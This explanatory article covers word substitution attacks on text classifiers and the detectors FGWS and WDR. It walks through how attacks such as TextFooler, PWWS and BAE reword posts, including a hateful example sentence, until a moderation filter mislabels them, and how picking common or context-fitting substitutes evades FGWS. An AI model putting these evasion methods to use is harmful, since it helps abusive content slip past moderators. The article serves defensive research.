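# Detectors of adversarial word substitutions in text classification

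## Word substitution attacks and where a detector fits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Websites use classifiers to screen posts for hate speech or spam, and researchers often study them on tamer tasks, such as sorting news items by topic or telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. People whose posts are blocked by a classifier have a reason to reword them. Since at least 2018, researchers have published programs that do this automatically, in what is called a word substitution attack, by replacing words with near-synonyms until the label changes. An attack detector is a separate program meant to recognise the reworded texts and flag them for a human moderator to review.

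### What a classifier outputs

The classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each label it could give a post. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

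*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), a study of how reliable attack detectors are, uses the example sentence "You are a horrible person". If a filter with two labels gives this sentence logits of 2.0 for "hateful" and 0.5 for "harmless" (all logits in this paragraph are invented), the probability of "hateful" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so logits of 5.0 and 3.5 would give the same result. If the logits are equal, each label has a probability of 50% and the text lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to the other. A rewording that changed the logits to 0.9 for "hateful" and 1.3 for "harmless" would move the sentence across that boundary, and the filter would label it "harmless" with 60% confidence.

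### How an attack finds the words

Most word substitution attacks first find the words the label depends on and then try replacements for them. The attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) finds these words by deleting one word at a time, running the classifier again, and recording how far the probability of the original label falls. In the example, deleting "horrible" might lower the probability of "hateful" by 27 points, from 82% to 55%, while deleting "person" might lower it by 8 and deleting any other word would barely change it. So the attack starts with "horrible". Replacing it with "awful" might leave the probability at 78%, with "dreadful" at 70%, and with "heinous" at 52%. None of these changes the label, so the attack keeps "heinous", which lowers the probability most, and goes on to "person". Replacing "person" with "human" lowers the probability to 40%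 and flips the label. The search stops at "You are a heinous human", which a reader would still take as the same insult.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a scathing film review that a classifier had labelled as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

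Jin and colleagues define a successful attack formally. F(X) is the label that the classifier gives to text X, and X′ is the modified text. The attack succeeds if F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a score of how similar the two texts are and ε is a threshold that the attacker sets. In practice, Sim comes from another neural network, which converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The score is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

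All of this takes many queries, where a query is one run of the classifier on one version of a text. The classifier must also return probabilities, because the attacker needs to know whether "heinous" lowered the probability of the original label more than "awful" did, even when neither changes the label. This is black-box access: the attacker sees the classifier's outputs but none of its internal values. An attacker with white-box access could skip the deletions and find the important words from the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Even the black-box assumption gives the attacker more access than some would have. For example, a website might tell its users only whether a post had gone through.

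### Five attacks that serve as test material

Researchers who build detectors seldom have attacked posts from real users to hand. They make their own test texts with published attacks, and five of these recur:

- PWWS, by Ren et al. (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and ranks the swaps by the drop in probability they cause and by how much the label depends on the word.
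- TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, takes up to 50 candidates from a table of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together, and keeps those that are the same part of speech as the original.
- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, blanks out a word and lets BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, propose what could stand there; some versions insert extra words as well.
- BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also draws its candidates from BERT but leaves the original word in place while doing so, which keeps the proposals closer to its meaning.
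- The genetic attack, by Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of modified versions, combines pairs of them, mutates the results and favours those with the highest probability for the wrong label.

The differences matter for detection. A swap from a synonym table ignores the rest of the sentence and can bring in an odd or rare word. A swap from BERT suits the sentence but may not mean the same thing. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that if "good" is blanked out in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad", so their attack has to filter the proposals for similarity.

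The attacks also differ in how many queries they need and how far they lower accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues ran three of them on film reviews averaging 215 words, against their own BERT-based classifier, which labelled 90.9% of the reviews correctly before any attack. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, and TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% with 1,134. The genetic attack needed 6,493 queries and lowered it only to 45.7%, though that figure comes from just 50 reviews. The attacks sometimes change more than a few words. TextFooler replaced 6.1% of the words in these reviews, about 13 per review, but 22% of the words in short news items, about nine out of 43.

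### Why a spell checker does not help

Some attacks misspell words. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two hateful sentences that evaded a classifier, one after "immigrants" was changed to "immgrants" and the other after Latin letters were replaced with similar-looking letters from foreign alphabets. A program that checks each word against a dictionary can flag both. But a word substitution attack leaves only correctly spelled English words in the text, because the replacements come from a synonym list or a language model's vocabulary, so the same check would not flag a replacement such as "heinous".

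A text can pass this check and still be very strange. Garg and Ramakrishnan show that TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises," which contains no spelling mistakes. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) says synonym attacks are popular because they satisfy constraints on vocabulary, grammar and meaning, which makes them harder for both programs and people to notice. That is a fair description of the attacks' goal, but not of every text they produce.

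### Making the classifier robust, or detecting the attack

One way to defend a classifier is to change it so that the substitutions no longer work. The simplest method is to generate adversarial texts, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Early results were mixed. Alzantot et al. added 1,000 such texts and found no gain against new attacks, even though the retrained classifier labeled nearly all of the added texts correctly, but Ren et al. report that training on texts from their own attack improved robustness.

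*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later compared eleven defences under the same rules, and its results suggest that retraining helps to a limited extent. The undefended classifier, again built on BERT, labelled 94.5% of news items correctly, but only 19.1% when TextFooler attacked. Adding adversarial texts to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 38.6%. The best result against TextFooler, 51.5%, came from a method that shifts the numerical representations of words during training in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. This method did not reduce accuracy on unmodified news. Almost half of the items still ended up with a wrong label, even though the attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an item and had a limited number of queries.

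A stricter approach is to guarantee robustness. *SAFER* (2020) calls a classifier certified robust on a text if it gives the correct label to every version that an attacker could produce by swapping words for entries in a fixed synonym table. The guarantee does not cover substitutions from outside that table, which an attacker is free to use. In the defence benchmark, the method from *SAFER* kept 46.6% of news items correct under TextFooler when defender and attacker shared a synonym table, and 31.8% when they did not. Its score rose to 78.6% in a variant that takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. Li, Xu and colleagues are wary of that number because votes give nearly all-or-nothing scores, which remove the gradual feedback that guides the attack's search. An attack that did not need such feedback might do better.

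Newer work continues in this direction. Chai and colleagues have a large language model rewrite each incoming post several times, run the classifier on every version and average the results, on the reasoning that a rewrite keeps the meaning of the post but not the particular words that misled the classifier. (They call the content classifier itself a "detector", a usage common in work on harmful content and easy to confuse with an attack detector.)

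An attack detector leaves the classifier unchanged. It labels a text as attacked or not attacked, usually after querying the classifier with altered copies of the text. It does not try to find the correct label and leaves the decision to a person. Rusert presents detection as an additional line of defence because robust methods often require retraining or extra queries. Many detectors also make extra queries, so their main advantage is avoiding retraining. Moderators must spend time reviewing flagged texts, so detection is worthwhile only if the flags are mostly right.

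### The order of checks

Rusert assumes a website that runs each post through the classifier first and may immediately reject any that do not pass. The detector then checks the posts that passed. If it flags one, a moderator looks at the text together with the classifier's label and the detector's output. Posts that the detector does not flag go online without human review.

Running the detector after the classifier saves queries, because the site doesn't probe posts it has already rejected. Suppose 1,000 posts of 20 words each arrive, and the detector has to rerun the classifier once for every word. The classifier's first pass takes 1,000 queries. Running the detector on every post would add 20,000, but if the classifier has already rejected 100 posts, the detector adds only 18,000. The saving is proportional to the share of rejected posts, so a spam filter that blocks half of what it receives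 saves far more queries than a hate speech filter that blocks one post in fifty. For a detector that needs only one extra query per post, the order hardly affects the number of queries.

A detector's position in the system affects which texts it has to judge. Behind a hate speech filter, it receives only posts labeled "harmless", so it has to catch attacks that changed the label from "hateful" to "harmless". Laboratory tests do not reproduce this restriction to one direction. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, attacked film reviews both from negative to positive and the reverse.

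Rusert does not always follow this sequence either. In one of the study's examples, moderators receive flagged posts that the classifier has already labelled as hate speech, and the study's overview of earlier work places detection before classification. A site could work that way, but it would need more queries and its moderators would have more posts to read.

### Measuring a detector

For the purpose of counting, an adversarial text is one that an attack has modified so that the classifier mislabels it, and a clean text is one that no attack has modified. Most tests use a balanced set with equal numbers of both. Rusert's has 1,000 modified and 1,000 original texts for three of its four datasets, and 436 of each for the smallest. Here is an invented result on a balanced set of 200:

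| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean texts | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean texts that it flags, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, here 85 out of 95, or 89.5%.

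F1 is a kind of average of precision and detection rate that stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which is 87.2% here. Accuracy is the share of all 200 texts that the detector classifies correctly, (85 + 90) / 200 = 87.5%. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean texts left unflagged.

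Single scores like these leave out a lot about how a detector behaves. A detector that caught only 75 of the adversarial texts but never raised a false alarm would also have an accuracy of 87.5%, but it would be a very different tool for a moderator. A program that flagged every text would be useless, and its accuracy would be only 50%, but its F1 would be 67%, which looks respectable without that baseline for comparison. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of adversarial texts among all the texts that reach the detector. The test set in the table was built with a share of one half. On a website the share would almost certainly be much smaller, and precision would be lower even if the detection rate and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

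### Two meanings of "attacked"

An attack can modify a text without changing the label the classifier assigns, and the definitions of adversarial and clean texts both exclude such a text. Whether a detector should flag it depends on whether "attacked" means only that someone has modified the text or also that the classifier now gets it wrong.

The literature uses both meanings. Jin and colleagues count a text as adversarial only if the label changes, and Alzantot and colleagues record an attempt that does not change the label as a failure. Rusert describes the detector's task as deciding whether an attack modified a text, even if the modification failed. Later in the same study, however, Rusert tests the detector on texts that the study's own attack modified while trying to keep the classifier's label correct, and counts every flag on those texts as a false alarm.

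A detector's score can depend on whether "attacked" means that a text was modified, or that it was modified and the classifier then mislabelled it. Suppose an attack modifies 100 texts and the classifier mislabels 80 of them. The detector flags those 80 and 12 of the other 20. Under the first definition, all 92 flags are correct. Under the second, 12 of them are false alarms, and precision drops from 100% to 87%.

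On a website that follows Rusert's sequence, many failed attempts would never reach the detector, because the site can immediately reject a hateful post that the classifier still labels "hateful" after the rewording. A reworded harmless post that the classifier still correctly labels "harmless" does reach the detector. If the detector flags it, the moderator sees a harmless text with a correct label and has no obvious way to tell that anyone has tampered with it.

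## Replacing rare words with common ones: FGWS

Word substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this tendency and used it to build a simple detector called frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). FGWS replaces the rare words in a text with common ones and checks how far the classifier's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the label depended on the rare words, so FGWS flags the text.

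### How much rarer the substitutes are

Mozes and colleagues measured a word's frequency as the natural logarithm of its count in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked a classifier of IMDb film reviews, the words it removed averaged 6.9 (about 1,000 occurrences) and the words it put in averaged 4.4 (about 80 occurrences). This gap of 2.5 makes the typical substitute about 12 (e^2.5) times rarer than the typical word it replaces. Some substitutes never occur in the training data. Without them, the average for substitutes is 5.0, and the typical substitute is about seven times rarer.

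The paper also reports an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. For PWWS on IMDb it is 1.0, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen removed word would be more common than a randomly chosen substitute about three times out of four. The two sets still overlap so much that a single rare word is weak evidence of tampering.

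Two crude baseline attacks in the paper help explain why substituted words tend to be rarer than the originals. The "random" attack replaces random words with random WordNet synonyms, without consulting the classifier. The "prioritized" attack uses whichever synonym most changes the classifier's confidence in the correct label. On IMDb, the random attack lowers the average log frequency from 7.6 to 3.4, a bigger drop than PWWS causes, so the drop does not require any attempt to fool the classifier. Most synonyms of a common word are probably less common than the word itself, so a program that picks from a synonym list will tend to choose rarer words.

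Rare words also seem to help the attacker. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made random substitutions in IMDb reviews to produce one version with rarer words and one with more common words. Classifiers did worse on the version with rarer words. They suggest this is because neural networks learn poorly from few examples. They also ran six attacks on three kinds of classifier. The average word frequency was lower than in the original in 91% of the adversarial texts and higher in 8%.

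Counting pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words raised the first figure to 93.5%. In one example, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", which is more common in the training data, but this created the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by", which never occur there. All six attacks take their substitutes from fixed resources such as WordNet, so these percentages do not cover attacks like BAE, which uses a language model instead.

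### The algorithm

FGWS handles each incoming text X in four steps:

1. It looks up the log frequency of every word in the classifier's training data and selects the words that fall below a threshold, δ.
2. For each selected word it gathers candidate replacements. These are the word's synonyms in WordNet and its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. The number of neighbours was six for IMDb and eight for the other dataset.
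3. It picks the most frequent candidate and makes the swap if that candidate is more frequent than the word already there. The result is a new text, X′.
4. It runs the classifier on X′ and compares the outputs. If y is the label that the classifier gave to X, and f(X)_y is its confidence in that label, FGWS flags the text when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

The label y is the classifier's prediction for the text as received, so for an adversarial text it is the wrong label. FGWS has no access to the unmodified text or the right label.

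Mozes and colleagues set both thresholds on validation texts, separate from the test texts. For δ, they tried different percentiles of the word frequencies and kept the one that best detected the prioritized attack. They then chose γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of the clean validation texts. The false alarm rate of around 10% in the results follows from this limit, and another user could choose a stricter one and accept a lower detection rate.

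The method needs one extra query per text and no access to the classifier's internal values, but it needs word counts from the training data. A website that trained its own classifier has these counts, but one that rents a classifier may not. The synonym search also takes time. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with 9 seconds to run the classifier once on all of them.

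### A film review, step by step

One of the test texts reads "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The classifier, built on a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, labelled it positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous". Each replacement is a synonym of the original word in some sense (a smart remark can be impertinent, and a sweet smell is odoriferous), but neither suits a comedy. The classifier then labelled the altered text negative with 56.3% confidence.

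Both substitutes are rare, so FGWS selected them. The most frequent candidates happened to be "smart" and "sweet", which restored the original sentence, and the classifier went back to 99.9% positive. Its confidence in negative, the label it had given the attacked text, fell from 56.3% to 0.1%. Because this is a drop of 56.2 percentage points, FGWS flags the text for any γ below 0.562.

FGWS can also work without recovering the original word. The genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive, with 88.7% confidence. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", which lowered the classifier's confidence in "positive" by 80 points and returned the label to negative, with 91.3% confidence.

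### Detection rates in the original tests

Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on IMDb reviews and on SST-2, a collection of much shorter passages from film reviews. These are the detection rates for attacks on the RoBERTa classifier, with the false alarm rates in the last row:

| Attack | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Prioritized | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic | 81.5% | 57.0% |
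| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| False alarms on clean texts | 9.3% | 11.4% |

FGWS's detection rate on IMDb ranges from 76.4% to 92.0%, but the top figure overstates its performance because it comes from the prioritized attack, which the researchers used to tune δ. On the two attacks published by other researchers, the detection rates were 76.4% and 81.5% on IMDb, and 57.0% and 65.6% on SST-2. These were strong results in 2020. FGWS had a higher detection rate than DISP, a detector that uses two BERT-based models to find and restore replaced words, in six of the eight comparisons.

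A 10% false-alarm rate might be too high for a moderator. When false alarms were limited to 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the adversarial texts on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit. At the low end of both ranges, it missed about two thirds of the adversarial texts.

### Where the errors come from

The paper's appendix includes some of FGWS's false alarms, which are clean texts it flagged as adversarial. One review compared a film to "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". Names and slang are rare words too, so FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". The classifier's confidence in "negative" fell from 83.6% to 34.3%. In another review, "wholeheartedly recommend" became "disagree recommend", and confidence in "positive" fell from 99.4% to 49.9%.

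GloVe is a likely source of such swaps. First names appear in similar contexts, and so do many words with opposite meanings, so a word's nearest neighbour in GloVe may not be a synonym. This does little harm in most texts. When Mozes and colleagues rewrote all the clean test texts with FGWS, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2.

FGWS misses some attacks because it tests only whether a word is rare in absolute terms. The finding behind it concerns the difference in frequency between a word and its substitute, but the detector has access only to the substitute. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "old" to "ancient", and the label went from negative to positive. "Old" occurs about 3,100 times in the training data and "ancient" about 160 times, so the substitute was nearly 20 times rarer. FGWS still left the review unchanged, presumably because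 160 occurrences put "ancient" above the threshold δ.

FGWS can also strengthen an attack by replacing the wrong word. In a passage about "special anime magic", PWWS had substituted three words, including "magic", which it changed to "deception". FGWS left all three substitutions in place and replaced "unmistakable", a word from the original text, with "subtle". The classifier's confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

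### Later tests against the same kind of attack

Against attacks that use synonym lists, the original results have held up reasonably well. Rusert ran FGWS again in 2025 on PWWS attacks, with three or four classifiers for each of four datasets. Accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 91.5%:

| Dataset | FGWS accuracy |
|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 88.7–91.5% |
| IMDb | 82.2–90.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 81.8–83.7% |
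| SST-2 | 63.0–82.3% |

The 63.0% is an outlier, since the other 13 results are all above 81%. It belongs to a classifier that labelled only 55.7% of unmodified SST-2 texts correctly, barely better than guessing between two labels. That left little correct behaviour for an attack to disrupt or a detector to restore, so the low figure probably reflects that classifier more than FGWS.

Rusert set δ to 0.9 and γ to 0.05, so a drop of more than five points triggered a flag. Rusert describes δ as a log frequency, but a log frequency of 0.9 would let FGWS replace only words that occur once or twice in the training data. The value is more likely the 90th percentile of word frequencies, which would match how the original paper set the threshold.

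*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tested FGWS, using two datasets and four classifiers, with 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts for each combination. Against PWWS and TextFooler, its accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 90.3%. The lowest figure came from PWWS attacks on an IMDb classifier built on ALBERT, a lighter version of BERT. Rusert measured 85.4% for the same dataset, attack and type of classifier. This 14-point gap is larger than many of the differences between detectors, and it may come only from the choice of thresholds or test texts.

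### Substitutes that suit the sentence

FGWS does much worse against BAE. The substitutes that BAE gets from BERT are words that are likely in that position, and likely words are often common ones, which FGWS leaves alone. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, compared FGWS with a detector of their own, using classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its scores against PWWS and BAE were far apart:

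| Dataset | F1 against PWWS | F1 against BAE | Detection rate against BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 89.5% | 65.6% | 50.2% |
| AG News | 89.5% | 55.8% | 44.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.9% | 29.4% | 18.5% |

The paper gives the detection rate for BAE on IMDb as 50.2% in one table and 55.2% in another. All three F1 scores against BAE are below the 67% that a program would get by flagging every text in a balanced set. On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS missed more than four out of five adversarial texts. Mosca and colleagues attribute the weakness to BAE's use of context in choosing substitutes.

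These numbers come from researchers promoting a competing detector, who had no strong reason to get the best out of FGWS. They did tune δ, however, and later tests also found weaknesses in FGWS. Zhu and colleagues, who also have their own detector, fixed the false alarm rate at 10% and tested attacks on BERT classifiers for three datasets. FGWS caught 88.2% to 91.0% of the PWWS texts but only 62.1% to 65.0% of the BAE texts. It still missed more than a third of the BAE texts, though this failure is less severe than in the 2022 tests, perhaps because the classifiers and thresholds were different.

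Like BAE, a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for grammar and fluency is harder for FGWS to detect. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, FGWS caught 64.1% to 79.7% of its texts, compared with 82.4% to 84.7% for ordinary TextFooler. An attacker can therefore lower the detection rate while still using synonyms, by choosing them more carefully.

Mozes and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They left open whether FGWS would work against attacks with a smaller difference in frequency, and tried limiting the attacks to substitutes that were as common as the words they replaced. This made the attacks substantially weaker because it left them with fewer candidates. If that held in general, an attacker could evade FGWS only by giving up much of the attack's success.

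The experiments were preliminary, though, and the paper gives no figures for them. The attacks they restricted also choose from a limited set of synonyms, so ruling out rare words removes many of the options. BAE instead uses BERT, which can offer many common words for the same blank, so an attacker using it loses less by avoiding rare words. That attacker would still have difficulty finding a common word that keeps the meaning of the text.

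## Removing one word at a time: WDR

FGWS looks for rare words, so an attack that picks common substitutes can evade it. Mosca and colleagues measured that weakness and designed a detector that tests how much the classifier's label depends on each word, regardless of how common the word is. Their method, word-level differential reaction (WDR), masks each word of a text in turn by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, then runs the classifier again. If a substituted word is causing a wrong label, masking it should restore the right one.

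This is expected because attacks are designed to change as few words as possible, so each substitute needs to have a large effect. Many attacks also stop as soon as the label flips, which means the classifier still gave the right label just before the last replacement. Removing that substitute will probably restore the right label. In an unmodified text, several words usually point to the same label, and masking one leaves the others in place.

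### The score for one word

Let y be the label that the classifier gives to the text as received, and let z_k(X∖i) be the logit of label k when word i of text X is masked. The score of word i is

WDR(i) = z_y(X∖i) − max z_k(X∖i), where the maximum covers every label k other than y.

A word's WDR score is the logit of the originally predicted label minus the highest other logit, both computed with the word masked. The score is positive if masking the word leaves the predicted label unchanged and negative if the label changes. A score of zero means that the masked text is on the decision boundary.

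The formula uses logits, but it can also be computed for a classifier that returns only probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two corresponding probabilities.

### A film review with two substitutions

Mosca and colleagues give the example of a review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and goes on to call the film "a sick joke". The classifier labelled it negative. An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label became positive. These are the scores for four of the words in each version:

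| Masked word | Score in the original | Score in the attacked version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

With "tough" masked, the logits are 2.14 for "negative" and −1.50 for "positive". The classifier had labeled the attacked review "positive", so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. The probability of "positive" falls from 98% to less than 3%. Masking "silly" instead of "tough" also restores the right label, so the wrong label depended on both substitutes.

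In the original review, "worst" is the most influential of the four words. Masking it leaves logits of 1.68 for "negative" and −1.75 for "positive", a score of 3.43. The classifier still gives "negative" a probability of 97% because the rest of the review is also hostile.

The attack did not change the word "absolutely", but it made the classification more sensitive to that word. Masking it hardly affects the score of the original text, but lowers the score of the attacked text from 4.02 to 0.79, close to the decision boundary.

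### Why one negative score is not proof

A negative score shows that the label depends on a single word, which also happens in unaltered text. For example, a classifier would probably label the invented review "The plot is thin, but the cast is superb" as positive, but might well switch to negative if "superb" were masked. The score for "superb" would then be negative.

Zhu and colleagues describe this problem in GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. These tend to be the substituted words in an adversarial text, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review, and masking too many of them causes false alarms.

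An adversarial text can also have no negative scores. If an attack has replaced several words, removing any one of them may not change the wrong label. Flagging every text with a negative score would therefore miss some adversarial texts and flag some unaltered ones. Mosca and colleagues instead train a second, much smaller classifier to detect adversarial texts from the whole list of scores.

### From a list of scores to a flag

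WDR first sorts the scores from the most influential word to the least. (The paper describes the first scores as the largest, which presumably refers to the largest effects, since the most influential words have the lowest scores.) Sorting discards word order, which is useful here because an attack can change words anywhere in the text. Without sorting, the detector would need training examples of suspicious scores in every position. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on sorted and unsorted lists of similar scores and got better results from the sorted ones.

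Texts differ in length, but the small classifier needs a list of fixed length, so WDR pads the list with zeros. The classifier is XGBoost, a standard method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Each tree applies at most three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether the lowest score is below −1. WDR uses 29 trees, which together give a probability that someone has attacked the text, and it flags the text if that probability is above 50%.

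Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them modified by PWWS to fool a DistilBERT classifier. They also tried five other learning methods. All six had F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4%, so the choice of method matters little once the WDR scores are available.

They then found that the first three positions in the sorted list had the most influence on XGBoost's output, and that negative values there made a flag more likely. This fits the idea behind the method, since replacing two or three words is often enough to change a label.

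The method works for any number of labels because the score is the predicted label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. Suppose a news classifier has four topics, and masking a word leaves logits of 3.0 for the predicted topic and 1.2, 0.5 and −0.8 for the others. The score is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. Each word gets one score regardless of the number of labels, so a detector trained on film reviews with two labels can process news items with four.

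### Other attacks and datasets, without retraining

A website cannot know which attack its users will choose, so it matters whether a detector trained on one attack can catch another. Mosca and colleagues tested this by applying the detector trained on PWWS and IMDb to other combinations. All the results in this table are for attacks on DistilBERT classifiers:

| Dataset | Attack | F1 | Detection rate |
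|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS (as in training) | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| IMDb | Improved genetic attack | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| IMDb | BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% |
| AG News | PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| AG News | BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% |

The detector did slightly better against TextFooler than against the attack it was trained on. It caught more than 95% of the BAE texts on IMDb and AG News, where FGWS missed about half. FGWS had the higher F1 in only five of 28 comparisons in the paper, all of them with PWWS.

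Changing the classifier sometimes made more difference. WDR's F1 on IMDb was 92.4% with a BERT classifier but about 84% with two older, simpler kinds of neural network.

F1 against BAE on IMDb is lower than against PWWS, even though the detection rate is higher, so the loss must come from false alarms. The two figures imply that the detector flagged at least a fifth of the clean reviews. BAE did not alter those reviews, so its word choices cannot be the direct cause. A possible explanation is that the clean half of the test set consists of the originals of the attacked texts. If BAE succeeds mainly on reviews already near the decision boundary, the detector would be unusually likely to mistake those originals for attacked reviews.

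The user can also move the 50% threshold. Mosca and colleagues report that at 50% the detector caught 95.2% of PWWS texts on IMDb, with a false alarm rate of 10.5%. Lowering the threshold to 15% raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false alarm rate to 17.7%. They describe this as a minor drawback because precision fell by only one point, from 92.5% to 91.5%. Those precision figures appear to be averages of the share of flags that were correct and the share of decisions not to flag that were correct. The share of correct flags alone falls from about 90% to 85%, and that is on a test set where half the texts are adversarial.

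### The trouble with short reviews

The weakest results in the table come from Rotten Tomatoes, whose reviews average 21 words. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter for its label, and each of these can look like an adversarial substitute. Masking the real substitutes still tends to restore the right label, so the detection rate stays fairly high. But the F1 of 74.1% implies that the detector flagged more than a third of the clean reviews.

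One might suspect that a detector trained on long IMDb reviews simply does not suit short ones. Rusert's tests in 2025 make this unlikely to be the main reason. Rusert trained a separate WDR detector for each dataset and tested it on PWWS attacks, and the short reviews remained the hardest:

| Dataset | Average length | WDR accuracy | False alarm rate on unmodified texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 words | 92.3–94.0% | 10.7–14.5% |
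| IMDb | 215 words | 80.3–88.2% | 9.4–19.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 21 words | 55.5–77.1% | 23.3–45.2% |
| SST-2 | 20 words | 64.0–80.8% | 25.7–43.0% |

The false alarm rates were measured separately, on unmodified texts only. WDR did worst with an ALBERT classifier for Rotten Tomatoes, where its accuracy was 55.5% (guessing would give 50%) and it flagged 45% of the unmodified reviews.

WDR did better on news items of 43 words than on film reviews five times as long, so length alone does not explain the spread. The task probably matters too. Masking one name, score or sporting term in a football report leaves plenty of evidence that the topic is sport, but a one-sentence film review may contain only one word of praise or blame.

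The classifier matters as well. On each of the three film review datasets, WDR worked better the more accurate the classifier was on unmodified texts. On Rotten Tomatoes, for example, the ALBERT and BERT classifiers labelled about 85% of the unmodified reviews correctly, and WDR's accuracy was 55.5% and 60.2%. RoBERTa and T5, a model that generates its label as text, labelled nearly 89% correctly, and WDR reached 77.1% and 75.6%. A better classifier may place ordinary reviews further from the decision boundary, so that masking one word is less likely to change the label. However, there are only three or four classifiers per dataset, and the pattern does not hold on AG News, where all the scores are within two points of each other.

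Rusert's results also reverse the original ranking, with FGWS more accurate than WDR in 10 of the 14 combinations of dataset and classifier. However, Rusert used only PWWS for this comparison, an attack that favours FGWS, and WDR might well have been the more accurate detector in the same tests with BAE.

Two other groups tested WDR on news items and longer reviews, with better results. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 80.1% to 97.0% against PWWS and TextFooler. The classifier again made a large difference. For PWWS on IMDb, accuracy was 94.6% with BERT and 80.1% with ALBERT. Zhu and colleagues tested only BERT classifiers and set the false alarm rate at 10%. WDR caught 91.4% to 96.6% of the BAE texts, depending on the dataset, while FGWS caught at most 65%.

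### The cost of masking every word

WDR queries the classifier once per word, in addition to the first run on the full text. For an average IMDb review of 215 words, it needs 215 extra queries, while FGWS needs one. In the timing test by Zhu and colleagues, WDR took 384.1 seconds, about 43 times as long as running the classifier once on each news item. This is close to the expected ratio, since the median item had 44 words.

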